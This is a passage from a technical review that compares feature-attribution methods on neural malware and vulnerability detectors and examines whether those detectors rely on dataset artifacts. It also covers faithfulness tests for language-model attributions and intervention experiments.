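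A better ranking makes this score fall faster as k grows. The researchers averaged the score over many inputs, plotted it against k and took the area under the curve. An area near 1 means that removing the features had little effect, so a smaller area indicates a better ranking.

Sparsity measures whether an explanation is short enough for a person to use. It is computed by scaling the relevance scores to the range from −1 to 1 and finding the share of them that lies within a distance t of zero, for every t from 0 to 1. When this share is plotted against t, the area under the curve is large if most features have almost no relevance. For one malicious Android app, LRP gave 14 features a score above 0.2, while LEMNA gave 2,048 features such a score. A sparse explanation can still be wrong if the few features it picks out are meaningless.

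Completeness means that a method returns a usable explanation for every input. (Work on IG uses the same word for the property that the scores add up.) A black-box method can fail if almost all altered copies get the same label as the original, because it then has too few examples of the other label to fit. For one harmless app, SHAP returned a score of zero for every feature. The researchers counted an input as incomplete if fewer than 5% of its altered copies received the opposite label.

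Stability is the overlap between the k most relevant features in repeated runs on the same input. For two runs with feature sets T₁ and T₂, it is |T₁ ∩ T₂| / k. Efficiency is the time needed to compute one explanation. Robustness means that an attacker cannot manipulate the input so that the explanation no longer reflects the prediction. Warnecke and colleagues rated all six methods weak on robustness, based on published attacks rather than their own.

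### Results on four security systems

The two Android malware detectors are Drebin+, which examines properties such as requested permissions, and DAMD, which examines the app's sequence of instructions. Mimicus+ is the PDF detector, and VulDeePecker is the detector for C and C++ source code. The researchers rebuilt all four detectors, which had accuracies of 90.8% to 99.4% on held-out data. The table gives each method's average over the four detectors.

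| Method | Accuracy area (lower is better) | Sparsity area (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.00 | 0.013 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.29 | 176 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.28 | 4.8 |

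The times come from the paper's figures for each system on an ordinary processor. The paper's summary lists 0.05 seconds for LRP, which is the sum of the four times instead of their average. The text also gives times under 50 milliseconds for both IG and LRP, but IG averaged 300 milliseconds.

Warnecke and colleagues recommended IG and LRP, or LIME when the parameters are unavailable, and concluded that white-box methods ranked better than black-box methods on every criterion. The averages support the recommendation of IG and LRP, but not the broader conclusion. LIME had a slightly better accuracy area than Gradients and was faster than IG, although its time excludes creating and classifying the altered copies. On VulDeePecker, LIME's accuracy area of 0.571 was marginally better than IG's 0.574. Access to the parameters is evidently not enough, since Gradients uses them and did poorly on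 the two systems that read sequences, with areas of 0.858 and 0.856.

The clearest failures were on DAMD, where a single app can have more than 500,000 instructions. Removing the instructions LEMNA ranked highest barely lowered the score (0.983), and SHAP did little better (0.966). The score was 0.499 with IG and 0.504 with LRP. LEMNA also took 690 seconds per app on average, and about an hour for the largest.

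No black-box method had an overlap above 0.48 between runs on any system, so more than half of its top features changed from one run to the next. On DAMD, two runs of LIME shared an average of two of their top 50 instructions, and two runs of SHAP shared fewer than one. This is to be expected for LIME and LEMNA, because 500 altered copies are too few to determine the coefficients of hundreds of thousands of features. More copies would probably make the results more consistent but slower to compute, so the benchmark measures how these methods perform with few copies rather than how well they can perform.

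Incomplete explanations were also common. By the 5% criterion, black-box methods could not properly explain 66.3% of the inputs for Drebin+, 44.9% for DAMD, 14.2% for Mimicus+ and 7.1% for VulDeePecker, an average of 33%. (The text of the paper says 29%, which Warnecke corrected in his thesis.) Most of the failures were on harmless apps. For Drebin+, only 24.2% of the harmless apps met the criterion, compared with 97.1% of the malicious ones. A few features make an app look malicious, and setting them to 0 makes it look harmless, but setting features of a harmless app to 0 rarely makes it look malicious. These methods may therefore be unable to show an analyst why a detector let an app through.

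The accuracy test also has weaknesses. It did not include a random ranking for comparison, so readers cannot tell whether SHAP's 0.823 is better than chance. Removing many features also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Warnecke's thesis mentions a proposed remedy, which is to retrain the model without the top features and measure how much accuracy it loses. But this does not measure how much the original model relied on those features. If a feature has an exact copy in the data, a retrained model can use the copy and lose no accuracy. In the benchmark's favour, LIME and SHAP, two of the methods that did worse than IG and LRP, also alter inputs by setting features to 0, so the test removed features the same way they do.

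### How far the methods disagree

The same overlap formula can compare two methods instead of two runs. Warnecke and colleagues compared the ten most relevant features from each method, or the top 50 for DAMD, and found considerable differences. For VulDeePecker, all six methods selected different features. For DAMD, the white-box and black-box lists overlapped very little. The lists for Drebin+ overlapped more, but not enough for one method to replace another.

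Some of this disagreement is random, since a method that reproduces barely a quarter of its own list on a second run is unlikely to match another method's list. But IG and LRP can still contradict each other, even though each gives the same result every time. One piece of code in the VulDeePecker data reserves space for 50 characters and then copies 100 into it. IG marked wmemset, the function that fills the source text, as important evidence of a vulnerability. LIME marked memmove, which does the copying, and scored wmemset as evidence against one. LRP, which Warnecke's thesis adds to the comparison, agreed with LIME on both function calls.

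The two most accurate methods in the benchmark gave opposite signs to the same function call. A programmer would agree with LRP, because the overflow happens during the copying, but that is a reason based on the code, and the network may still have used wmemset. An analyst who tries several methods and keeps the explanation that makes the most sense will tend to conclude that the network understands its task, whether or not it does.

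### Explaining a copy of the model

Black-box methods are the obvious choice for an auditor who can query a detector but can't access its parameters. Warnecke and colleagues tested an alternative that security researchers call model stealing. The auditor sends many inputs to the detector, trains a new network to reproduce its answers, and applies a white-box method to the copy.

The researchers made three copies each of Drebin+ and Mimicus+, with one, two or three hidden layers of 200 units, and computed explanations with LRP. For Drebin+, the copies shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original and about 85% with each other. For Mimicus+, the overlap was about 55%. The researchers considered these results better than those of black-box methods and called copying a good alternative to such methods.

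The method requires unlimited queries and a suitable collection of inputs, and even then three of the ten features were wrong for Drebin+ and four or five for Mimicus+. A more accurate copy may not solve this, because networks that give nearly the same answers can rely on different parts of the input, as Teney and colleagues demonstrated. The copy could have a shortcut that the original lacks, or miss one that it has. An artifact found in a copy is a reason to test the original by changing the suspected feature, which the auditor can do with queries alone.

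### Later comparisons in security

Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, applied versions of the same six criteria to IG, LRP and a related method, DeepLift, using three network traffic datasets. They reported high scores for completeness and robustness, but neither result adds much evidence. They treat white-box methods as inherently complete because these methods have access to the whole model. They adapted their robustness test from an attack on LIME and SHAP, but white-box methods have their own weaknesses, which other attacks exploit.

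SHAP's stability depended on the implementation. *Extending XReason* (2025) ran SHAP twice on the same examples of network traffic and got identical scores, whereas the earlier benchmark found 28% overlap. Repeatable scores can still be wrong. The paper also computed formal explanations, which are minimal sets of features that provably account for a prediction, and compared their feature rankings with those of SHAP and LIME. The average rank correlation was only 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME.

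These correlations understate the agreement because the formal ranking has only two levels, for features inside the set and those outside it. If a tenth of the features were inside, even a ranking that placed all of them at the top would reach a correlation of only about 0.52. Averages of 0.14 and 0.18 are still low, and for some examples both methods had negative correlations.

A more basic problem is how to define a feature's absence. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) distinguishes two versions of SHAP. The interventional version fills in missing features with values from other files, which can produce combinations that no real program would have. The conditional version avoids such combinations by averaging over values that are plausible given the features still present, but it can give relevance to features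 the model never uses.

The two-cue example from the previous section shows how large this effect can be. Half the connections are attacks, the address agrees with the label in 98% of cases and the behaviour does in 90%. Suppose that a detector uses only the behaviour and outputs 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 0.5. Among connections from suspicious addresses it is 0.98·0.90 + 0.02·0.10 = 0.884, because most of these connections are attacks. For a connection where both cues point to an attack, the formula that Mohseni and colleagues derive gives

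relevance of the address = ½ · (0.884 − 0.5) = 0.192

The behaviour receives the remaining 0.308. Conditional SHAP therefore attributes 38% of the rise to the address, although the detector ignores it. An analyst relying on this result would report a shortcut that does not exist. Interventional SHAP correctly gives the address 0. It is better for finding shortcuts, even though it has to query the model with unrealistic inputs.

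Mohseni and colleagues also prove that the sign of an unused feature's relevance can flip when the dataset changes, and that redundant features dilute relevance. If m features carry the same information and the model uses only one, conditional SHAP gives each 1/m of the total relevance. An artifact that leaves ten redundant traces in a file could therefore seem a tenth as important as it is.

Their experiment on dilution is less convincing than the proof. They added exact copies of 20 features to a collection of Windows programs, and the original features lost 49.5% of their relevance, close to the predicted half. They describe the detector as fixed, but they explain the results by whether its decision trees split on the originals or the copies. Trees can split on the copies only if they are trained with the copies present. A detector trained that way may really use the copies, and the relevance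 SHAP gives them would then be correct. With a second type of detector, the average loss was 37.9%, and some groups of features lost more than 80% while others gained.

### Which methods work on language models

The systems in the 2019 comparison had four to six layers. Language models are much larger and use a design called the transformer, which multiplies parts of the input with one another and repeatedly rescales the results. The basic LRP rule was not designed for these operations, so *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses a variant called AttnLRP, with special rules that keep the scores stable. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes how to compute LRP for transformers efficiently, in one backward pass, by multiplying each input by a modified gradient.

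With these rules, LRP can do much better than IG. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared methods on transformers that process gene activity data, by masking the genes that each method ranked highest. LRP scored 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140 in three sets of results, where higher is better. IG, which had the best accuracy in the 2019 benchmark, scored 1.160, 0.068 and −1.576. Random rankings scored close to 0 each time, so IG did worse than chance in the third set. LRP's lead may not hold for every transformer or every test. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines how LRP disagrees with the effect of removing one part of the input at a time.

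Tests based on removal are harder to interpret for language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. The relevance scores must predict the effect of changing the input, within a stated tolerance, and the changes must be of a kind the model was trained on. By this standard, gradient methods fail the first condition, because the effect of a tiny change does not predict the effect of removing a word. Methods that alter the input fail the second, because ordinary models are not trained on text with missing words. The paper proposes training models on masked text from the start, which does not help with existing models.

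Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a separate flaw in two existing tests. Both tests keep or delete each word at random, with a probability that depends on its relevance score. One measures whether the relevant words are enough to preserve the model's output, and the other measures how much the output changes without them. In the first test, a method that gives every word a high score does better because it keeps more words. On film reviews, random relevance scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18, and the random scores did better on the test, 0.132 to 0.089.

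Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. The 2019 benchmark avoided this problem because it removed the same number of features for every method. Huang and Chan then tested eight methods, including a new one of their own, on versions of the language models Llama and Mistral with seven to eight billion parameters. In the sufficiency test, all eight beat random scores on average, but none was clearly the best. In the deletion test, their own method came first on both models. On one of the models, IG scored 0.499, the same as random scores.

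Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the rankings were wrong at the top or the models needed more context to do the task. Either way, someone who reads only the top ten words of an explanation is relying on the part with the weakest evidence. Comparing a method with random rankings on the model being explained takes little effort and is more informative than relying on a benchmark of other models.

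Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so something in the prompt may affect the answer indirectly, by influencing an earlier step of the model's reasoning. Explanations also have to account for this indirect influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) represents these influences as a graph instead of scoring only the direct effect on the answer. In 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, with versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the graph was more faithful than the ordinary scores every time, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average improvement was 16%.

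Outsiders can see only the output text of many commercial models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested explanations in this setting by removing the sentences that each method had marked as the source of an output. Removing them had a limited effect for every method, because a model can often write plausible text from what it memorised in training. A small change in the output may therefore mean that the explanation was wrong, or that the model used the sentence but did not need it.

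Relevance scores can also describe features inside a language model instead of words in its input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computed scores for 116 such features, then changed the features directly to measure their real effects. The SHAP and IG scores had correlations of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects but no reliable relationship with their direction, so a positive score did not indicate which way strengthening a feature would push the output.

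## What explanations showed in four security systems

The evidence that networks fit quirks of their training data comes from four detectors that Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt from published designs. They trained each one on data from the original research and held back a quarter of the examples for testing, or a fifth for VulDeePecker. All four detectors scored well on the held-back examples.

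| System | Input | Network | Examples | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicus+ | 135 yes-or-no properties of a PDF file | fully connected, two hidden layers | 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless files | 99.4% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Drebin+ | properties of an Android app, such as its permissions | fully connected, two hidden layers | 129,013 apps | 98.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
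| DAMD | an Android app's sequence of instructions | convolutional, six layers | 1,260 malicious and 863 harmless apps | 94.9% | 96.7% | 92.4% |
| VulDeePecker | 50 tokens of C or C++ code | recurrent, five layers | 10,444 flawed and 29,313 sound snippets | 90.8% | 83.7% | 80.2% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of malicious or flawed examples that the detector catches. A convolutional network applies small filters along its input, which makes it good at detecting local patterns. A recurrent network processes one token at a time and carries information forward from earlier ones.

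The researchers then read a selection of explanations and judged whether the features with the highest relevance were related to security. The evidence is much stronger for some of the four systems than for others.

### Mimicus+: malicious PDF files

Two features that count JavaScript elements dominated the explanations for malicious files. JavaScript appears in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones, so a rule that flagged every file containing it would classify 91% of this collection correctly.

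JavaScript is better described as a genuine sign of an attack than as an artifact, although an attacker may be able to avoid using it. The malicious file that Warnecke and colleagues examined in 2019 attacked the JavaScript engine of the program that opened it, so JavaScript was part of the attack. The collection does exaggerate how useful the feature is, because half of the files are malicious. If only one file in a hundred were malicious, and JavaScript remained as common among malicious files and among benign ones, 13% of the files with JavaScript would be malicious, compared with 94% in the collection.

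The test results suggest that evading the detector by avoiding JavaScript, which worried Warnecke and colleagues, would be harder than it sounds. About 12% of the malicious files have no JavaScript, which comes to roughly 150 of the 1,250 in the test portion. The detector missed only two or three malicious files in total, so it must have recognised nearly all of those 150 by other features. The list below gives some other highly ranked features, each with the accuracy of a rule that used only that feature.

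| Feature | Harmless files that have it | Malicious files that have it | Accuracy of the feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript elements | 6.0% | 88.0% | 91% |
| Differing entries for the producing software | 97.5% | 16.6% | 90% |
| Font objects | 98.4% | 20.8% | 89% |
| Digits in the title | 68.6% | 4.8% | 82% |
| Trailer sections | 89.3% | 97.7% | 54% |
| End-of-object markers | 100.0% | 99.6% | 50% |
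| Average position of page markers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 50% |

The traces of an ordinary document, such as fonts, predict the label almost as well as JavaScript does. They could be a genuine sign that a file is harmless, since a file built only to carry an attack needs no text and so no fonts, or they could reflect where the collectors found their harmless files. The explanations do not show which is true, but Warnecke and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that an attacker could easily add fonts and a title with digits in it.

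The features that the researchers singled out as odd are weaker evidence. They named the number of trailer sections (a structural part of a PDF file) and the number of boxes in US letter size, which can hardly have much to do with security. But the trailer feature alone classifies only 54% of files correctly, so it cannot account for much of the network's accuracy. The position of the page markers cannot distinguish the classes, because practically every file has a value for it. Integrated Gradients (IG) still ranked it among the top features for malicious files. This may be a side effect of the method, because with a baseline of zeros, IG can assign relevance to a feature that equals 1 in every file.

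The researchers had converted every count to a yes or no, recorded as 1 or 0, so the network could learn whether a file had trailer sections but not how many. In 2019, Warnecke and colleagues blamed the oddities on this conversion. In the 2020 version, they called the oddities artifacts in the dataset, and Warnecke's thesis mentions both causes. The inventors of LEMNA had introduced the conversion to make their explanation method work on this kind of data, so the method may have helped create the oddities that explanations later revealed.

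Mimicus+ probably used features that would not hold up against an attacker who knew about them. The evidence that these features are artifacts of the collection is only suggestive.

### Drebin+: properties of Android apps

Drebin+ uses properties that a program can extract without running the app. These include the hardware and permissions the app requests, the function calls in its code, and the web addresses it contains. There are hundreds of thousands of possible properties, but each app has only a few of them.

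The explanations for malicious apps mostly made sense. In 2019, Warnecke and colleagues published the complete ranking of features for an app from the FakeInstaller family, which makes money by secretly sending text messages to premium-rate services. Both IG and LIME ranked the permission to send text messages first. The function call that sends them came third with IG and second with LIME. Permission to read the phone's state and a call that looks up the SIM card's country also scored highly.

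However, ".FirstActivity", which IG ranked second and LIME ranked third, does not describe behaviour. It is the programmer's name for one of the app's screens, and changing it would not change what the app does. If other FakeInstaller apps use the same name, it helps to recognise more copies of this family but not other malware that sends premium messages. The researchers did not discuss this feature, although it is at least as good a candidate for an artifact as the ones they named.

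The explanations for harmless apps marked three properties as relevant: a touchscreen, a launcher entry (which gives the app an icon to tap) and internet permission. Because these are common in both harmless and malicious apps, Warnecke and colleagues concluded in 2020 that together they form an artifact. In 2019, they had only raised this as a possibility.

This result has another explanation. A harmless app may be classified as harmless mainly because of what it lacks, such as permission to send text messages, but most of the methods cannot show this. IG with a baseline of zeros and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both give a score of zero to any property the app does not have. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA only switch properties off, so they don't measure the effect of adding one. These methods can therefore assign relevance only to properties the app has, and nearly every app has a launcher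 entry.

Frequencies like those for Mimicus+ would help decide between these interpretations, but Warnecke and colleagues did not report them for the three properties. If, for example, 95% of harmless apps and 90% of malicious ones had all three, finding them all in an app would raise the odds that it is harmless by less than 6%, while finding at least one missing would double the odds that it is malicious. A network that used the properties this way would have learned a real but minor pattern.

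Arp and colleagues provide firmer evidence of an artifact in this kind of data. They noticed that harmless and malicious apps tend to come from different stores. About 80% of the more than 11 million Android apps in the AndroZoo collection come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who draws harmless and malicious apps from the collection without considering this will partly be comparing stores.

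To measure the effect, they trained a linear classifier on the kinds of properties that Drebin+ uses. With 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from two Chinese stores, the classifier caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, it caught 84.6%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because most of the apps were harmless. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com, which indicates where an app came from rather than what it does.

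Arp and colleagues found a similar imbalance of sources in the original Drebin collection. They used a different classifier and different apps, so their experiment does not prove that Drebin+ relied on the address, but it makes this kind of artifact more plausible than one based on touchscreens.

### DAMD: the instructions inside Android apps

An explanation for DAMD can cover hundreds of thousands of instructions, so Warnecke and colleagues looked only at those with the highest relevance. They chose three malware families whose behaviour was well documented.

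For GoldDream, the top instructions belong to a function that intercepts incoming text messages and phone calls and saves the information before the malware sends it to a server. For DroidDream, they lead to two functions of a service that the malware installs after taking control of the phone. For DroidKungFu, they lead to the part of the program that decrypts the attack code.

In all three families, the highlighted code was the malicious code. Warnecke and colleagues describe no artifact in DAMD in 2019 or 2020, and Warnecke's thesis calls the result remarkable. Yet they write in the conclusion of the 2020 paper that they identified artifacts for "all considered systems under test", which their analysis does not support for DAMD.

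DAMD may still rely on artifacts that the researchers did not find. In 2019 they reported analysing only nine of the 1,260 malicious apps. They discussed no explanations for harmless apps, although such explanations revealed the artifact in Drebin+.

The nine apps also don't show what the network learned from the malicious code. Within each family, the highlighted sequences were identical, which Warnecke and colleagues took as proof that DAMD had learned a crucial characteristic of the families. But a network that had memorised one passage of GoldDream's code would respond to the same instructions as one that could recognise message interception in any app, so a relevance score cannot distinguish them.

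The held-out test may not distinguish them either. Warnecke and colleagues put 75% of the apps in the training portion and do not mention keeping each family in a single portion. With a random split, an app with four relatives in the collection has only a 0.4% chance (0.25⁴) of having none of them in the training portion. The detector could therefore score well by matching passages it had already seen. That would be enough to catch further copies of known malware, but the 94.9% accuracy is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch new families. Keeping each family in a single portion would test this.

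Whether a family's code counts as an artifact is debatable. The code does real harm, so its link with the label is not an accident of how the data was collected. But the number of near-copies in the data depends on what the collectors happened to find, and it determines how much a network gains by memorising them.

Arp and colleagues repeated their comparison of app stores with a linear classifier that used instruction sequences, the kind of input DAMD takes. The classifier caught 88.3% of the malware from Chinese stores but only 73.4% of the malware from Google Play. The score for Chinese stores may have been higher partly because the classifier could tell the stores apart. Malware that gets past Google's checks may also be harder to detect, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

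### VulDeePecker: flaws in source code

VulDeePecker is meant to find errors in how C and C++ programs use buffers, the blocks of memory that hold data. A program that copies more into a buffer than it can hold overwrites other memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Its code snippets come from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of software flaws, and from SARD, a collection of test programs. Since 73.7% of the snippets are sound, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 73.7% accurate, compared with 90.8% for VulDeePecker.

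Before code reaches the network, a program replaces most names and numbers with placeholders such as VAR0 and INT0 and cuts longer snippets to 50 tokens. This can remove the information that determines whether the code has a flaw. In the previous section's example, which copies 100 characters into space for 50, the numbers 50, 0 and 100 all become INT0. If the programmer had reserved space for 100 characters, the code would be safe, but its tokens would be the same, so no network could classify both versions correctly.

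Cutting the snippets causes a similar problem. In an example from Arp and colleagues, a program copies a string into a buffer of 11 characters, but the snippet omits the string, so a programmer could not tell from it whether the string fits. They classify such cases as inaccurate labels, because the label describes the full program and cannot be inferred from the snippet. They do not estimate how many snippets are affected. On affected snippets, the network can beat guessing only by using some other feature that correlates with the label.

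#### The most relevant tokens

To find out what the network used, Arp and colleagues computed LRP scores for the entire training set and took the ten most relevant tokens from each snippet. The table shows how often each token made the top ten. For a rough comparison, the last column gives the chance that ten tokens picked at random would include it, based on one 41-token snippet that the researchers print as an example.

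| Token | Snippets with the token in the top ten | Chance in the example snippet |
|---|---|---|
| `INT1` | 70.8% | 58% |
| `(` | 61.1% | 69% |
| `*` | 47.2% | 24% |
| `INT2` | 45.7% | does not occur |
| `INT0` | 38.8% | 43% |
| `char` | 38.8% | 58% |
| `]` | 32.1% | 43% |
| `+` | 31.1% | 58% |
| `VAR0` | 28.7% | 43% |
| `,` | 26.0% | 43% |

Arp and colleagues took the brackets and commas in the table as a sign that the network relied on artifacts, because these tokens occur throughout C code, whether or not it has a flaw. But a common token will often make the top ten by chance. The opening bracket occurs four times in the example snippet, so a random choice of ten tokens would include it 69% of the time, more often than LRP did across the training set. LRP also included the comma and the closing square bracket less often than a random choice would.

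A single snippet is an unreliable standard for almost 40,000, and a proper comparison would need the frequency of each token in the whole collection. The two tokens that clearly exceed this standard are ones that a programmer might also check. `INT1` stands for a number, often the size of a buffer, and `*` marks either a multiplication or a pointer (a reference to a place in memory). A recurrent network's response to a token also depends on the tokens before it, so the relevance of an opening bracket may partly reflect the function name that precedes it. The token counts are therefore weak evidence of an artifact.

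#### Buffer sizes

Arp and colleagues also classified a random selection of snippets by hand and noticed that some buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class. They then counted the sizes of all character buffers the code initialises.

| Buffer size | Occurrences in flawed snippets | Occurrences in sound snippets | Share in sound snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 53 | 76% |
| 32 | 1 | 115 | 99% |
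| 100 | 2,049 | 4,315 | 68% |
| 128 | 2 | 24 | 92% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 96 | 96% |

Sizes 32, 128 and 1,024 are clear artifacts, since a buffer of 32 characters is no safer in itself than one of 100. Sizes 3 and 100 are much less informative, because snippets containing them have no flaw about as often as snippets overall (73.7%). The three artifacts occur only 242 times in total, so even a detector that used them perfectly would benefit on less than 1% of the snippets.

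More seriously, these buffer sizes show that the collection has artifacts, but not that VulDeePecker relied on them. Arp and colleagues connect the sizes to the high relevance of the INT tokens, which often represent buffer sizes, but they also explain that the placeholders make it impossible to tell how big a buffer is. The network receives a placeholder whether the number is 32 or 100, so it cannot use the difference directly. It might use something related, such as how many different numbers a snippet contains, which could explain the relevance of `INT2`.

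#### A much simpler model

The best evidence about VulDeePecker comes from a model that needs no explanation method. Arp and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, on short sequences of tokens. It computes

score = b + Σ_g w_g · n_g

where n_g is the number of times that the three-token sequence g occurs in the snippet, w_g is the weight that the model learned for that sequence, and b is a constant. A snippet with a high enough score counts as flawed. Apart from the order within each group of three tokens, the model ignores where anything stands in the code.

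They compared it with VulDeePecker and with AutoSklearn, a library that automatically combines standard models. Warnecke's thesis adds logistic regression, another linear method. In the table, AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen flawed snippet higher than a randomly chosen sound one.

| Model | Parameters | AUC | Flaws detected at 2.9% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 0.984 | 81.8% |
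| AutoSklearn | 850,000 | 0.982 | 89.4% |
| Logistic regression | 66,000 | 0.982 | 96.1% |
| Linear support vector machine | 66,000 | 0.986 | 96.3% |

The linear method missed 37 of every 1,000 flaws, compared with 182 for the network, even though its model was 18 times smaller. Their AUC values are almost equal, so the network ranks snippets almost as well overall. It does worse when false alarms have to be rare, as a programmer would want them to be.

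A copy overflows a buffer when the copied data is larger than the buffer. A three-token sequence can contain a call to a risky function, but it cannot relate the buffer's size in one line to the copy's length in another. The linear model therefore detected 96% of the flaws without comparing the two, so a high score on this collection is no evidence that a detector can determine whether data fits into a buffer.

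Some of the useful sequences may be legitimate warning signs. Code that calls a function with a history of causing overflows deserves a closer look, much as a PDF file with JavaScript does. But the presence of the call doesn't show whether the programmer used the function carefully.

The result also does not show that the network used the same sequences as the linear model. Arp and colleagues say only that VulDeePecker probably combines special tokens instead of using the order of the code. They add that a linear classifier would have been enough to discover this. If so, the strongest finding in the four case studies did not require explanations, although explanations had led the researchers to suspect VulDeePecker in 2019.

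### From four systems to a general tendency

A single clear case can show that a high held-out score doesn't prove that a network has learned its task, but four systems provide little information about how often networks fit artifacts instead. Even if Warnecke and colleagues had drawn the four at random and found convincing artifacts in all of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of affected systems would run from 40% to 100%. If VulDeePecker is the only convincing case, the interval would be 1% to 81%. The later review found such artifacts in a fifth of 30 papers. That is compatible with one convincing case among four, since at that rate the chance of finding at least one is 59%.

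The researchers chose the systems to cover three types of network and different kinds of input, so they are not a random sample. They are also not fully independent, because the apps used to train DAMD are a subset of the Drebin collection. Arp and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own case studies, which they picked from fields they had published in. They consider this acceptable because they wanted to show how such mistakes can affect results, not to measure how common they are.

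The researchers also didn't compare these networks with a detector known to have learned its task. Such a detector might also give some relevance to brackets, page markers or touchscreens, and without knowing how much, it is hard to say when an odd feature should count against a network. The researchers decided which features were unrelated to security after seeing the rankings, and someone who expects artifacts will find candidates in almost any list of 135 properties.

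Linear models can also fit quirks of the data. One linear classifier used the web address of Google Play, and linear models did better than the neural network on the VulDeePecker data.

In his 2024 thesis, Warnecke concluded that "many" neural networks for security rely on artifacts and are not yet ready for use in the real world. He no longer wrote that all the systems had artifacts. The new wording allows for DAMD as an exception, but his evidence still came mainly from the same four systems.

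## Changing the data to prove what a model relies on

A high relevance score is a reason to suspect that a model uses an artifact, but the score may be a side effect of the explanation method, as it may have been for the touchscreens and launcher entries in Drebin+. Even a correct score does not show how many decisions depend on the feature. To find out, researchers have to change the suspected feature in the data and measure the effect on the model's answers.

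A feature can also correlate with a label across a dataset without the model using it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained BERT and a later variant, RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In their training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. To test such cues, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove the cue without changing the relationship between the sentences. They then measured how far the trained model's probability for the associated label fell.

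BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not rely on cues for contradiction that BERT used, although both were trained on the same data. In models that classify sentiment, none of the candidate cues passed the test. The rewriting removed several cues at once from examples that contained more than one, so part of an effect credited to one cue may belong to another.

### What different changes measure

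The two-cue intrusion detector shows how much the result depends on the kind of intervention. It follows the address, which is 98% reliable, over the behaviour, which is 90% reliable.

| Change | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | performance on the original collection |
| Collect both classes from the same addresses and retrain | 90% | performance when the source gives nothing away |
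| Put random addresses in the test set only | 50% | how the trained model responds to misleading addresses |
| Blank out the addresses in the test set only | 90% | how the trained model does with its other cue |
| Remove the addresses everywhere and retrain | 90% | how well the other cue can replace the address |
| Train a trivial model on the addresses alone | 98% | how far the artifact alone solves the dataset |

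Only the two test-set changes are tests of the original detector, and their results differ widely even though both "delete" the same feature. Using a random address lowers performance by 48 points, because it misleads the model half the time. Leaving the address blank lowers it by 8, because a blank counts as 0 in the formula and the model's decision then depends on behaviour.

Retraining produces a new model, so it measures how well a model can learn from the remaining data. The trivial model shows that the artifact is enough to solve the dataset, but a network with the same score might have solved it another way.

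### Malware and harmless apps from the same store

Arp and colleagues ran several of these tests alongside their review of 30 security papers, a fifth of which had artifacts. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and a third person helped settle disagreements. The reviewers counted a problem only if the text, code or data made it clear. Unrepresentative data, a common cause of artifacts, was at least partly present in 27 papers.

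In their Android experiment, the classifier caught less malware when the malicious apps came from Google Play, as the harmless ones did, than when they came from two Chinese stores. A second experiment, in the paper's appendix, helps show whether malware on Google Play is simply harder to detect. The researchers built a separate dataset for each of three stores, with 10,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious apps in each.

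| Source of harmless apps | Source of malware | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Anzhi and AppChina | 96.4% |
| Google Play | Google Play | 84.6% |
| Anzhi | Anzhi | 80.1% |
| AppChina | AppChina | 76.2% |

The classifier easily caught malware from the Chinese stores only when the harmless apps came from elsewhere. When the harmless apps came from the same stores, this malware was harder to catch than malware on Google Play. The classifier's advantage in the first row therefore came largely from differences between the stores. Some of those differences may be in how the apps behave. For instance, harmless apps in the Chinese stores may request more permissions and so look more like malware.

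The lower rows also show that the classifier could catch at least three-quarters of the malware without any difference in source to exploit.

Arp and colleagues also drew apps at random from the whole AndroZoo collection, regardless of store. This gave an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.885, compared with 0.879 for Google Play alone. They call the difference a clear sign of biased sampling, but 0.006 is too small to show much. The store artifact had a much larger effect in the collection that the researchers built to expose it, where F1 fell from 0.970 to 0.886.

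### Deleting a feature before or after training

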